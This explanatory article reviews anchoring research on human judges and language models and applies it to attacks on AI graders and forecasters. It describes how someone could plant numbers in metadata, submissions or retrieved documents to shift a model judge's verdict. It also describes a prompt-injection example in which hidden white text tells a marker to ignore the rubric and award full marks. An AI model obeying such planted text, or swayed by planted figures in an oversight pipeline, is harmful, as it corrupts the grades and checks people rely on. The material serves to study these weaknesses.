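# Anchoring attacks on model judges: how planted numbers bend AI graders and forecasters

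## What is anchoring, and how could a planted number bend a model judge?

Anchoring is the tendency of a judgment to shift towards a number the judge saw shortly beforehand. Psychologists call that number an anchor, and they have studied the anchoring effect in people since the 1970s. It now matters whether language models are also susceptible, because companies, schools and AI developers use them to mark work, filter content and estimate how likely events are. The text these models read usually contains numbers already, and someone who gains from a particular verdict might plant another.

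### The wheel experiment and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at 10 for one group of participants and at 65 for another. Each participant first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. The wheel had nothing to do with UN membership, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

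People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8, which is 40,320. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the numbers in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw them in descending order. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then extrapolated too little from that partial product.

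In 1995 Jacowitz and Kahneman, in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, introduced a way to measure the strength of the pull. Their anchoring index divides the gap between the two groups' median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median under high anchor − median under low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, that gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55, or about 0.36. The index is 0 if the choice of anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors did, which happens when everyone repeats the anchor they were given. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, put the usual human result at around 0.4 to 0.6.

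According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), Jacowitz and Kahneman first asked 53 students to estimate 15 quantities without an anchor, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of their answers as the low and high anchors for another 103 students. For the length of the Mississippi, the median guess was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 among students first asked whether the river was longer or shorter than 70 miles, and 1,500 among those given 2,000 miles as the anchor, for an index of 0.62. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made the guesses more accurate. The index measures how far anchors move guesses, whether or not they move them closer to the truth.

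The anchoring effect also depends heavily on what the judge already knows. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that the language model gpt-oss-120B had a median index of exactly 0 on general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 on questions about invented quantities, where the anchor was almost the only information the model had.

The wheel is the best-known example of anchoring, but it may not be typical. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found a large effect overall but a smaller one, or even none, for random numbers. Numbers that look as if they might mean something tend to have a stronger effect, so an attacker would presumably choose one of those.

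### How a model judge works

A model judge is a language model that scores, labels or ranks work, usually against a written rubric. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, built a typical one. Its prompt contains the task (such as summarising a text), the submitted answer and the rubric. The model returns a score from 0 to 5 and a short rationale. The scoring guidance divides the scale into bands, such as "good" from 3 up to 4 and "very good" from 4 up to 5. The researchers counted an answer as accepted if it scored at least 4.0. In the production systems this design imitates, an answer below the threshold goes back for revision and then returns to a judge.

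A modest average shift in scores can change many pass/fail decisions or hardly any, depending on how many answers score near the threshold. If a stray number lowers a score by 0.3, an answer that would have earned 4.2 now fails, while one that would have earned 2.5 fails either way.

The verdict also depends on the rubric and other context given to the model. *PReMISE* (2026) treats the rubric as part of a measuring instrument, observing that the same model measures something different when the rubric changes. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) likewise defines a judge's reliability as dependent on context. If the rest of the prompt can change the measurement, an old score left in the prompt might change it too.

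Model judges have faults unrelated to anchoring. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes a study in which models marked more generously than people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found substantial noise even among advanced models when they checked work against fine-grained rubrics. To isolate an anchoring effect, researchers therefore have to give the same judge the same work many times, with and without the number. Kapetanovic and colleagues made 100 separate calls for every combination of model, task, prompt condition and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is).

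By 2026 such judges had spread well beyond research. According to Kapetanovic and colleagues, they moderate content, decide whether a draft needs another round of revision, arbitrate between AI agents and score the outputs from which other models learn human preferences. In that last use, a distorted score could affect the next model's training. Developers of research and coding agents use judges to check long pieces of work that few people have time to read. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) look back on the first year their organisation, No More Marking, used AI judges to assess pupils' writing. Universities are exploring AI marking to reduce staff workload. Judges can also form part of an oversight pipeline, a chain of automated and human checks used to decide whether to accept an AI system's output or conduct.

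A model forecaster is similar to a model judge. It receives a question about a future event, often with news articles or other documents, and returns a probability. Forecasting platforms enter such systems in tournaments. A less formal version is probably more common. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), for example, describes models that combine conflicting estimates from several sources to inform decisions in fields such as medicine and finance.

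### Where a number can enter, and who can put it there

A model judge's context is everything it reads in one call. Numbers can enter that context at several points, which different people control.

| Place in the context | Example | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata from earlier rounds | A prior score of 2.5 attached to a resubmitted answer | The pipeline's operator, the earlier judge, anyone able to edit the stored records |
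| Scored examples in the prompt | A sample essay with a mark of 3 out of 5 | The operator, and whoever supplies the samples |
| The submitted work | A report that mentions the grade another reviewer gave it | The author, whether a student, a company or an AI system |
| Retrieved documents | A web page that gives a base rate or a market price | Anyone able to publish or edit a page that the search will find |

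Metadata can expose a judge to an anchor without any attacker. A score from one round can remain visible in the next as a tag on the revision, a label passed between pipeline stages, or the result of a model's earlier assessment of its own work. In their experiment, Kapetanovic and colleagues added only two lines, one giving the attempt number and the other the prior score.

An interested party can most easily plant a number in the submitted work, since the author chooses every word of it, but that number comes from someone with an obvious stake in the result. Outsiders cannot normally edit metadata, but a judge has little reason to doubt a number found there. An author who can choose where to submit first might also plant a number indirectly, by getting a flattering mark from a lenient judge and relying on the pipeline to pass it to the next one.

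A planted number is an anchor that someone puts in a judge's context to move the verdict. It differs from prompt injection, a better-known attack in which someone hides an instruction in text that the model should only assess. For example, a student might add a line in white type at the end of an essay telling the marker to ignore the rubric and award full marks. That attack works only if the model obeys, and because a command addressed to the marker is recognisable, a defender can build a filter to look for it.

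A line saying that an earlier reviewer gave the essay 4.8 looks like ordinary information, and many pipelines include such lines for good reason. Because it contains no command, a filter that searches for instructions may well miss it, and a filter that removed every number would make most work impossible to grade. However, a successful prompt injection can dictate the verdict, whereas an anchor usually moves it only part of the way toward the planted number, so an author who starts far below the threshold may gain nothing.

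### Bias and misinformation

A number can mislead a judge in two ways. The first is through an error of reasoning. For example, one test item by Huang and colleagues tells the model that a slot machine stopped on 114, then asks for the weight of a pelican in kilograms. The slot machine result carries no information about the pelican's weight, so the model is biased if that number changes its estimate.

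Now suppose that a forecaster must estimate how likely a clinical trial is to succeed, and a document in its context gives a success rate of 70% for trials of that kind when the real figure is 10%. A forecaster that raises its estimate is reasoning soundly from bad data, as a careful analyst would with the same document. Better reasoning would fix the slot-machine error, but it would not protect the forecaster here unless something in the context suggested that the figure was false. Someone has to check the number or its source.

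Jhang (2026) separates the two experimentally in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. For each question, Jhang sets one anchor at 1.5 times the true answer and the other at the true answer divided by 1.5, so a true answer of 600 gives anchors of 900 and 400. Jhang presents these numbers to the model as the output of an unrelated random-number generator in one condition and as figures from a reliable reference source in another. Jhang defines source selectivity as the anchoring index under the reliable framing minus the index under the random one. A judge that discounts irrelevant numbers and uses informative ones should score well above zero. Jhang points out that a low score isn't necessarily a flaw, because a model that can answer correctly without the anchors may reasonably ignore them under both framings.

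Some cases fall in between. Pradhan and Goley gave models a workplace message thread in which four sources disagreed about a figure such as a customer retention rate. One source backed its dissenting estimate with a plausible method and an impossible statistic: a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400. All six models nearly always identified the flaw when given that claim alone and asked for a statistical review, but they mostly let it pass in the thread. Averaged over this and two other scenarios, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In one trial, the other sources clustered around 82% and the dissenter claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the interval as suspicious but still estimated 52–55%, most of the way to the dissenter's figure.

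The number moved the models because they trusted its source. Pradhan and Goley also asked them which source they would rely on most, without requesting an estimate. The models chose the one with the impossible statistics 76–100% of the time, against 7–36% when the same source made a bare claim. This is not anchoring in the sense of the wheel, and it is hardly sound reasoning from bad data, since the models could have recognised the data as bad.

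An earlier score is ambiguous in a similar way. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues note in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* that the sum a plaintiff demands in damages is arguably not a fully irrelevant anchor, because it may convey how badly the plaintiff suffered. A real mark from a competent earlier judge is likewise evidence about the work, or at least about its previous version. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their prior scores at random but presented them to the judge as genuine. Because the judge had no way to know the scores were random, a shift towards them shows that the second evaluation was not independent of the first, but it cannot show that the model would follow a number it knew to be random.

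Most of these studies measure susceptibility and do not simulate an attacker. Researchers place a number in the context, or reproduce one that a pipeline would leave there, and record how far the verdict moves. Kapetanovic and colleagues, for example, drew every prior score from the range between 0 and 3.99, below the acceptance threshold, because accepted answers do not come back for another round. Such low scores would suit a rival who wanted good work rejected, but the experiment did not test the high scores that someone would plant to get a weak answer accepted. A real attacker could also try many values and wordings and keep whichever worked best, but would first need write access to the right part of the context, which the experimenters had from the start.

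## How far do irrelevant numbers move human judges and other experts?

The participants who guessed at African membership of the UN probably knew little about it. Judges have years of training, a penal code that limits their options and a defendant whose liberty depends on their decision, so psychologists wanted to know whether anchors would still affect their sentences. Sentencing is also much like what a model judge does, since it involves reading a file, assessing how serious the matter is and turning that assessment into a number on a scale.

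### Throwing dice for a sentence

The best-known evidence comes from *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006), which reports four experiments with legal professionals in Germany. Two of them used a fictitious case about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Englich (2006) explains in *Blind or Biased?*, a review of this research, that legal experts helped write the case file and that participants also read the relevant passages of the penal code. Experienced judges found the file realistic and complete, but their decisions ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison, which left plenty of room for an anchor to influence them.

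In one experiment, researchers recruited practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years of experience on average, at a training conference. Each participant read a case file, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The researchers told them that this figure was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants rated the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose their own sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

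Some participants might not have believed that the demand was random, so the researchers had a second group, junior lawyers with some early experience of criminal courts, generate it themselves. They threw dice that the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine, and wrote the result on their questionnaires as the prosecutor's demand. Although 79% of these lawyers said the figure was irrelevant to their decision, those who threw a nine gave longer sentences than those who threw a three.

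Another experiment used a rape case, and the number came from a more realistic source, a journalist. The journalist asked some participants whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others the same question about three years. Participants who heard the higher number again gave longer sentences. The remaining experiment was designed to look for a mechanism. People who had seen a high sentencing demand thought of incriminating arguments more readily than people who had seen a low one.

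A meta-analysis of anchoring in law by Bystranowski and colleagues includes three of these experiments. It reports the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The d was 0.83 for the journalist's question (42 participants), 0.71 for the demand that the researchers said was random (39) and 0.80 for the dice (52). If sentences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.80 means that nearly four in five people in the high group gave a longer sentence than the average person in the low group.

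These samples are small. On the same scale, the 95% confidence interval for the dice study runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, and the lower end for the announced random demand is close to zero. About one in five of the dice throwers did not call the figure irrelevant, and they may account for part of the difference. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, add that participants may not have taken the study seriously because dice are so strange in sentencing. They also describe the dice throwers as judges. By Englich's account, the throwers were junior lawyers, and the practising judges and prosecutors only read a demand that the researchers called random.

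Judges encounter irrelevant numbers in real cases too. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack list the mass media, visitors to the hearing and the judge's own family and neighbours as possible sources, in a passage reproduced in The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*.

### Units, caps and case order

Rachlinski and colleagues looked for arbitrary influences that a judge might encounter in ordinary work. They gave hypothetical cases to judges at professional conferences and changed one detail for some of the judges.

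Judges' sentences shifted even when the form gave no number and only the unit of time changed. At a conference in Denver in 2010, researchers asked judges from across the United States to sentence a man who had pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter after stabbing another customer in a bar. Half the forms asked for a sentence in years and half in months. The 71 judges who answered in years gave 9.7 years on average, while the 60 who answered in months gave 66.4 months, or about five and a half years. Only 13 of those 60 went above nine years, the median among judges who answered in years.

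The result suggests why anchors affect judges, although a unit is not strictly an anchor. Judges may agree on how serious a killing is and still have no stable way of turning that view into a length of time. Alternatively, they could have reasonably taken the word "years" as a sign that the crime was serious, because some jurisdictions use months for minor crimes and years for serious ones. Rachlinski and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the whole distribution of sentences shifted and experienced judges already know that manslaughter is serious.

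Their next experiment used Canada's cap on damages for pain and suffering. The country's Supreme Court set the cap at 100,000 Canadian dollars in 1978 and tied it to inflation, so it stood between $332,236 and $367,160 at the time of the study. The researchers gave 115 Canadian judges, who already knew the cap existed, the case of a programmer who still had headaches and numbness four years after a road accident. The researchers expected awards of $30,000 to $50,000, far below the cap. The median award was $57,500 among judges who read nothing about the cap and $85,000 among those who read its exact amount.

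Most of that difference came from the version in which the defendant mentioned the cap, where the median rose from $45,000 to $100,000. It rose only from $55,000 to $60,000 when the file attributed the reminder to neither side, and from $87,500 to $97,500 when the plaintiff gave it. Judges may have inferred that a defendant would mention the cap only if the injuries were serious, which would make the number somewhat informative. The comparison between versions is weak because each group had only 14 to 26 judges, and the medians of judges who saw no reminder ranged from $45,000 to $87,500 across the three conferences.

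The shift was larger among 65 newly elected trial judges in New York, which has no such cap. The researchers told half of them to suppose that a cap of $750,000 applied. The median award was $250,000 in that group and $100,000 in the other. No judge in either group awarded more than $750,000, so the cap raised the median award without limiting any award.

In the experiment on case order, judges sentenced two unrelated defendants, one for manslaughter and one for a much less serious crime. Half of the judges sentenced the manslaughter defendant first. The lesser crime was a threat with an unloaded pistol for the military judges and an assault in the victim's home for the others. The table gives average sentences in years, and the Dutch figures include suspended sentences.

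| Judges | Lesser crime, taken first | Lesser crime, after manslaughter | Manslaughter, taken first | Manslaughter, after lesser crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military (75) | 1.15 | 1.61 | 8.52 | 6.65 |
| Arizona (39) | 0.56 | 0.82 | 9.12 | 9.06 |
| Dutch (62) | 0.14 | 0.76 | 6.46 | 5.79 |

All three groups punished the lesser crime more severely after a manslaughter case. Only the military judges clearly showed the reverse effect, and they gave a 22% shorter sentence for manslaughter if they had just dealt with the threat case. In Arizona the difference was about three weeks, and the Dutch difference of eight months could easily be due to chance. Rachlinski and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that judges may have felt freer to raise a short sentence than to lower a long one.

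The effects look large as percentages, but the sentences moved only part of the way to the anchor. When the military judges had just sentenced the threat, their manslaughter sentences moved about a quarter of the way from the usual level towards the threat sentence. When the order was reversed, their threat sentences moved about 6% of the way towards the manslaughter sentence. Contrast could have pushed the sentences the opposite way, since a threat might look trivial next to a killing, but the researchers saw no sign of that.

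Something similar happens in real courts. In *Judicial Scarring*, a study of felony sentencing in Cook County, Illinois, Srinivasan (2023) estimated that judges give 13% longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The effect was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of charge, which suggests that something besides the length of the murder sentence carried over to later cases.

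### When someone with a stake supplies the number

In the case-order experiment, the judges produced their own anchors. An attacker would have to supply one, as litigants routinely do. In an earlier experiment by the same team, federal magistrate judges set damages for a badly injured plaintiff. Half of them first ruled on a motion in which the defendant argued that the case did not meet the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. The motion was frivolous, and virtually all the judges denied it. The judges who ruled on it then awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the $1,249,000 average among judges who never saw it.

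An even more casual remark raised the damages that administrative law judges awarded for mental anguish in a discrimination case. The plaintiff mentioned seeing a similar claimant win compensation on a "court TV show". The median award was $6,250 when the plaintiff gave no figure and $50,000 when the plaintiff said that the claimant on the show had received $415,300.

Rachlinski and colleagues concede that numbers like these are arguably not irrelevant. Judges could have taken the frivolous motion as a sign that the defendant honestly believed the case was worth little, and a large award on television as a sign that such cases are serious. The researchers concede the same about experiments in which judges followed figures that the law told them to disregard. In their view, the dice experiment was the only earlier study of judges that directly tested an obviously irrelevant number.

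Other experiments kept the number but removed the speaker's authority. Englich reports that even experienced trial judges followed a sentencing demand from a first-year computer science student. In another study, a spectator shouted either "Give him five years in jail!" or "Set him free!", and this also influenced sentences. This result may be fragile, since Bystranowski and colleagues extract two comparisons from the study, one with a d of 0.92 and the other only 0.16.

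Evidence is mixed on whether extreme numbers move judgments more than moderate ones. In a mock-jury experiment that Rachlinski and colleagues describe, plaintiffs asked for $20,000, $5 million or $1 billion in the same personal injury case, and compensation rose with the request. Other researchers have found that an absurd demand can damage the plaintiff's credibility. When Bystranowski and colleagues sorted studies by the size of the anchor, medium anchors produced the largest effects, but the differences were not statistically significant. Compared with a control group, the average d was 0.59 for medium anchors and 0.19 for the highest ones, a category with only five comparisons.

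The same analysis suggests that the party who names a figure first has an advantage. Plaintiffs' demands had an average effect of d = 0.82, significantly larger than that of other kinds of anchor. Defendants' counteroffers averaged 0.24, which was not clearly different from zero.

Evidence from actual litigation is harder to interpret, because lawyers ask for more when injuries are worse. A study of Maryland courts avoids much of that problem by looking at sentencing forms that officials had filled in wrongly. The errors made the forms recommend the wrong sentence, and the judges' sentences followed the mistaken recommendations. A model judge is in a similar position when it reads a corrupted score in a record it has no reason to doubt. However, judges are supposed to consider these recommendations, so the Maryland judges were misinformed rather than biased by an irrelevant number.

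Anchors may sway real juries less than mock ones. Researchers who analysed videotapes of jury deliberations concluded that jurors reacted less favourably to plaintiffs' demands than experiments had implied, and that fears about lawyers' anchors seemed overstated.

### Does expertise protect?

*Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* reports that neither expertise nor experience reduced the anchoring effect in the German experiments. According to Englich, experienced judges in this line of research differed from junior lawyers only in feeling much more certain about judgments that were just as biased.

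Irrelevant numbers also seem to sway property agents. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale published an experiment in which agents estimated what a house would sell for. Rachlinski and colleagues summarise the result as showing that meaningless variations in the listing price heavily influenced the estimates. A listing price is normally a useful clue to a house's value, so the agents had some reason to trust it, as does a model judge given an invented prior score. Still, valuing houses is the agent's job, and a confident independent valuation should have limited the effect.

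Pooled results suggest that anchors may move professionals slightly less than laypeople. In the legal studies that used a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found an average d of 0.49 for legal professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In studies that compared a high anchor with a low one, the figures were 0.84 and 0.94. Neither difference was statistically significant. They note that an earlier meta-analysis of negotiation also found a somewhat smaller effect among professional negotiators, but that difference was not significant either.

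Part of the explanation may be that expertise takes different forms. Knowing the relevant facts weakens anchoring in people too, though research that Rachlinski and colleagues cite finds that it does not eliminate the effect. A judge who knows criminal law still can't recall the correct sentence for a twelfth supermarket theft, because no single correct number exists. The judge has to choose one within the range the law allows. If this is right, anchors should influence experts more when they mark an essay against a rubric than when they answer a factual question.

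### Average effects and the trouble with random numbers

Bystranowski and colleagues pooled 93 comparisons from 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them legal professionals or law students. The average effect size (d) was 0.58 for comparisons between an anchor and no anchor, and 0.91 for comparisons between a high and a low anchor. Part of the gap arises because a high–low comparison can combine an upward pull with a downward one. The researchers also suggest that people who receive no anchor supply their own, which spreads out the control group's answers and makes d smaller.

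Both averages are probably too high, because small studies that find little effect are less likely to be published. Trim-and-fill uses the resulting lopsided pattern in published results to estimate how many are missing and add them back. Bystranowski and colleagues added 14 results to each set, which cut the averages to 0.40 and 0.62. They warn that such corrections are unreliable when the true effect varies between studies, and here it seems to vary widely. In a single paper by Franck and colleagues, whose participants included experienced international arbitrators, the high–low comparisons range from 0.03 to 1.75. Unpublished results also aren't consistently weaker than published ones. They averaged 0.73 against 0.54 in the control-group set, but were slightly lower in the high–low set.

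*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis of the whole field, reports a similar average effect, with a Hedges' g of 0.825 (g is essentially d corrected for small samples). The effect remains large after the researchers adjust for what they call extensive publication bias. But it shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random, when it comes from a different dimension, such as a length shown before an estimate of weight, or when it is incidental, meaning that people see the number without comparing it to the thing they are judging.

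The dice study's d of 0.80 is close to the average for all anchors, although its number was random and should have been among the weaker ones. With 52 participants, luck could explain some of the discrepancy. The dice number was also more likely than most random numbers to sway the lawyers. It was in months, like the sentence itself, and the questionnaire presented it as a prosecutor's demand. The lawyers had to compare it with the sentence they thought right before giving their own. Both dice values were plausible, since sentences in that experiment ranged from one to twelve months on probation. A number mentioned in passing, or one in unrelated units, would have none of these features.

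Two experiments allow a more direct comparison because each tested both relevant and irrelevant anchors. According to the results that Bystranowski and colleagues tabulate, Glöckner and Englich (2015) found a high–low d of 1.49 with a relevant anchor and 0.74 with an irrelevant one. Reyna and colleagues (2015) found 0.93 with a meaningful anchor and 0.54 with a meaningless one. Each figure is based on only 44 people, but both experiments suggest that irrelevant anchors still affect judgments, though considerably less than relevant ones.

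Across the legal literature, relevance seems to matter less. In the control-group studies, the average d was 0.52 for irrelevant anchors and 0.59 for relevant ones. However, the anchors that Bystranowski and colleagues classed as irrelevant included a journalist's suggested prison term and an award on a television court show. A judge might reasonably wonder whether such numbers are informative, because they look like sentences and awards. The 0.52 average is therefore weak evidence about the effect of obviously random numbers.

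No one appears to have published a replication of the dice experiment with a large sample of sitting judges, which would be the obvious way to settle the matter. Rachlinski and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the effect of arbitrary anchors in more realistic settings needed further investigation, and their own studies used caps, units and earlier cases instead of random numbers. Bystranowski and colleagues, who finished their search in 2019, called for researchers to replicate the existing legal experiments. For now, the evidence that plainly random numbers affect legal professionals' judgments comes mainly from two small experiments by one research group, while the evidence for numbers that look meaningful is much broader.

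One bolder claim about anchoring has failed to replicate. In 2005 Mussweiler and Englich reported that numbers flashed on a screen too briefly for people to recognise had shifted their estimates of the average temperature in Germany and the price of a car. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records that Röseler and colleagues (2021) ran two large, preregistered close replications. They found no sign of anchoring, even after allowing for whether participants had noticed the flickering. This does not undermine experiments in which people read the number and think about it. But Mussweiler and Englich were also two of the three researchers behind the dice study, which is another reason for an independent laboratory to repeat it.

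## Do language models anchor when they estimate quantities?

Some language models almost copy an irrelevant number when they estimate a quantity, while others are unaffected by it. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the model already has a confident answer. Estimation questions are a good place to start because they resemble the wheel experiment and have no rubric to complicate the result.

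### Random numbers and recent models

Jhang ran one of the most recent tests, Experiment A. It covered OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at low and high reasoning settings, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small model run with its reasoning mode off. Each of the 50 questions has a positive numerical answer that can be checked. Thirty come from SynAnchors, Huang and colleagues' dataset, and Jhang wrote the other 20.

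In the direct format, where the model gives a single number, each question had five versions: one without an anchor, two with a high or low number labelled as random, and two with the same numbers labelled as reliable. The random versions also asked whether the true answer was higher or lower than the number. Every answer came from a fresh call, so the model could not see its other answers, and it had no tools or web search.

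Jhang measured the pull with a logarithmic version of the anchoring index:

log anchoring index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

Logarithms compare estimates by ratio, so twice the truth counts as just as far off as half the truth. Because Jhang's anchors are the true answer multiplied and divided by 1.5, the denominator is always ln 2.25, or about 0.81, apart from rounding. If the true answer is again 600, the anchors are 900 and 400. A model that answers 660 after the high anchor and 550 after the low one has moved by a ratio of 1.2, so its index is ln 1.2 divided by ln 2.25, or about 0.22. Jhang calculates the index for each question and then averages the results.

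With the random numbers, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.946. In the example, a model with that average would answer about 880 after seeing 900 and about 409 after seeing 400, even though it is told the number is unrelated to the question. gpt-oss-120b averaged 0.039, equivalent to answers of about 610 and 591. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-6.1-sol also had small averages.

Jhang committed in advance to testing whether the index was above zero for Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and detected no effect in either model. With only 50 questions, the tests could have missed a small effect. The average for gpt-oss-120b is well below 0.10, which Jhang had set as the smallest effect that would matter.

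The experiment's main weakness is that the stronger models knew too many of the answers. In a trial run on ten other questions, gpt-6.1-sol and both Gemini settings triggered a check for prior knowledge, so Jhang did not use them for formal tests of anchoring. A model that can recall the right figure doesn't need a hint, so its low index may reflect knowledge of the facts more than general resistance to irrelevant numbers.

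Knowledge also complicates source selectivity (the reliable index minus the random one), since a strong model can score near zero simply by knowing the answer. Qwen3-8B could hardly score well because its index for random numbers was so high that copying every reliable figure exactly would have given it a selectivity of only 0.054. Jhang found that the models did not respond uniformly to the two framings.

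Another of Jhang's experiments avoids this problem because there was no correct answer to recall. The models judged how likely it was that one of two everyday options would be better for a fictional person. Changing which option an independent adviser recommended shifted the probability by at least 5 percentage points in every configuration. Jhang's tests confirmed no such effect for a label or default that the prompt described as randomly assigned. These cues were not numbers, so the experiment doesn't measure anchoring, but it suggests that models can give less weight to information described as random.

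### Knowledge and confidence

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Joy Bose directly varied whether the model had knowledge to draw on. gpt-oss-120b ignored anchors on general-knowledge questions and almost copied them for invented quantities. The general-knowledge result fits Jhang's. Bose's median anchoring effect on familiar facts was exactly zero while Jhang's mean was slightly above it, perhaps because a median ignores the few questions on which an anchor does shift the model's estimate.

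Bose points out that copying the anchor for an invented quantity may not be a bias, since the model had nothing else to go on. If so, the model differs from people mainly in how much it relies on the anchor when it partly knows an answer. People rely on the anchor partly in such cases, whereas gpt-oss-120b appeared to rely on it completely or not at all. But Bose tested only the two extremes of knowledge, and the model might also rely partly on the anchor for questions it half knows.

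Even for invented quantities, the model did not follow an implausibly small anchor on 3–4% of items and instead gave an estimate many orders of magnitude larger. Someone who planted an absurdly low figure to lower an estimate could therefore occasionally raise it.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman (2026). Although knowledge and confidence usually go together, that study found that resistance to anchors depended on how strongly a model favoured its current answer, whether or not the answer was right. Models could resist anchors when they were confidently wrong, and models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

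A simplified example shows why this might happen. A language model scores each possible next piece of text and converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose only two answers are in contention, and the anchor adds one unit to the score of the answer closer to it. If the other answer originally led by four units, its probability falls from 98% to 95%, and the model will still nearly always give it. If it led by only 0.4 units, the same addition lowers its probability from 60% to 35%, and the answer closer to the anchor becomes the more likely one.

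A model that is confident but wrong would ignore a planted number, so this kind of resistance doesn't necessarily reflect good judgment. The same model might also ignore a true number that could have corrected it. Confidence on factual questions may also be a poor predictor of how a model will behave as a judge, since a newly written essay has no established grade for the model to recall.

Owusu and colleagues tested smaller models on harder questions. They took 100 questions from a public collection of human anchoring studies and gave each one nine possible answers, including the true value, a low anchor and a high anchor. Before the question, the prompt mentioned a slot machine that had produced one of the anchors. In the control version, a string of Xs replaced the number. They then averaged the nine values, weighted by the probability the model gave each, and measured how far the anchor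 had moved this average. The table shows these shifts as a percentage of the range of possible answers. "Instruct" marks models further trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Shift after low number | Shift after high number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2% | +13.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −14.1% | +20.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.5% | +4.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −6.3% | +2.3% |

All four models' estimates moved towards the slot machine's number, whether it was high or low. In one question the true answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49, so a 20.2% shift would add about seven days to the estimate. The estimates shifted even though the prompt mentioned the number only in passing and never asked the model to compare it with the answer. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that random and incidental numbers have little or no effect on people. However, the number was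 also one of the nine options, which may have made it easier for the model to choose than in an open question.

Jhang labelled numbers as random but asked strong models questions they could often answer. Bose used unanswerable questions, but with anchors that might have been informative. Owusu and colleagues combined irrelevant numbers with difficult questions, but their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. A better test of whether the strongest models are biased would give them a number they know to be random and a question they can't answer.

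### Do larger models and longer reasoning help?

Huang and colleagues compared 11 models on SynAnchors and found that larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were less susceptible to anchors. According to Jhang, who summarises this research, Takenami and colleagues (2025) also found weaker anchoring in reasoning models during simulated price negotiations. However, Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

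The trend may depend more on knowledge than on size. Larger models have usually learned more facts, so fewer questions leave them uncertain enough for an anchor to matter. If so, their advantage should shrink when nobody knows the answer. Consistent with this, the estimates of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model with 120 billion parameters, followed the anchor almost completely on Bose's invented quantities. Size also can't explain the differences that Owusu and colleagues found. The Qwen models have slightly fewer parameters than the Llama models, but the gap between their low-anchor and high-anchor estimates was three to four times as large.

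Comparing reasoning models with other models raises a similar problem, because they may also differ in training, age and knowledge. Jhang's results cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of size, since Qwen3-8B was both the smallest model and the one with its reasoning switched off. Varying the amount of reasoning within the same model is more informative.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) found that no amount of reasoning changed the anchoring effect. Anchoring was also the only bias in the study that consistently moved the models in the same direction as people. For almost every other bias and model, the shift went the opposite way. The anchoring result rests on only five questions, so it does not overturn the broader comparison by Huang and colleagues. But it suggests that some of reasoning models' advantage may come from something other than longer thinking. Reasoning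 can help a model notice that an anchor is irrelevant, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

### Why famous test questions are a problem

Language models are trained on many accounts of the classic psychology experiments, including their results. This contamination can distort a test in either direction. The test understates a model's susceptibility if the model has memorised the true answer to a well-known question, because the anchor then has little effect. A model that recognises the experiment may also reproduce the behaviour described in textbooks, in which case the test overstates the effect.

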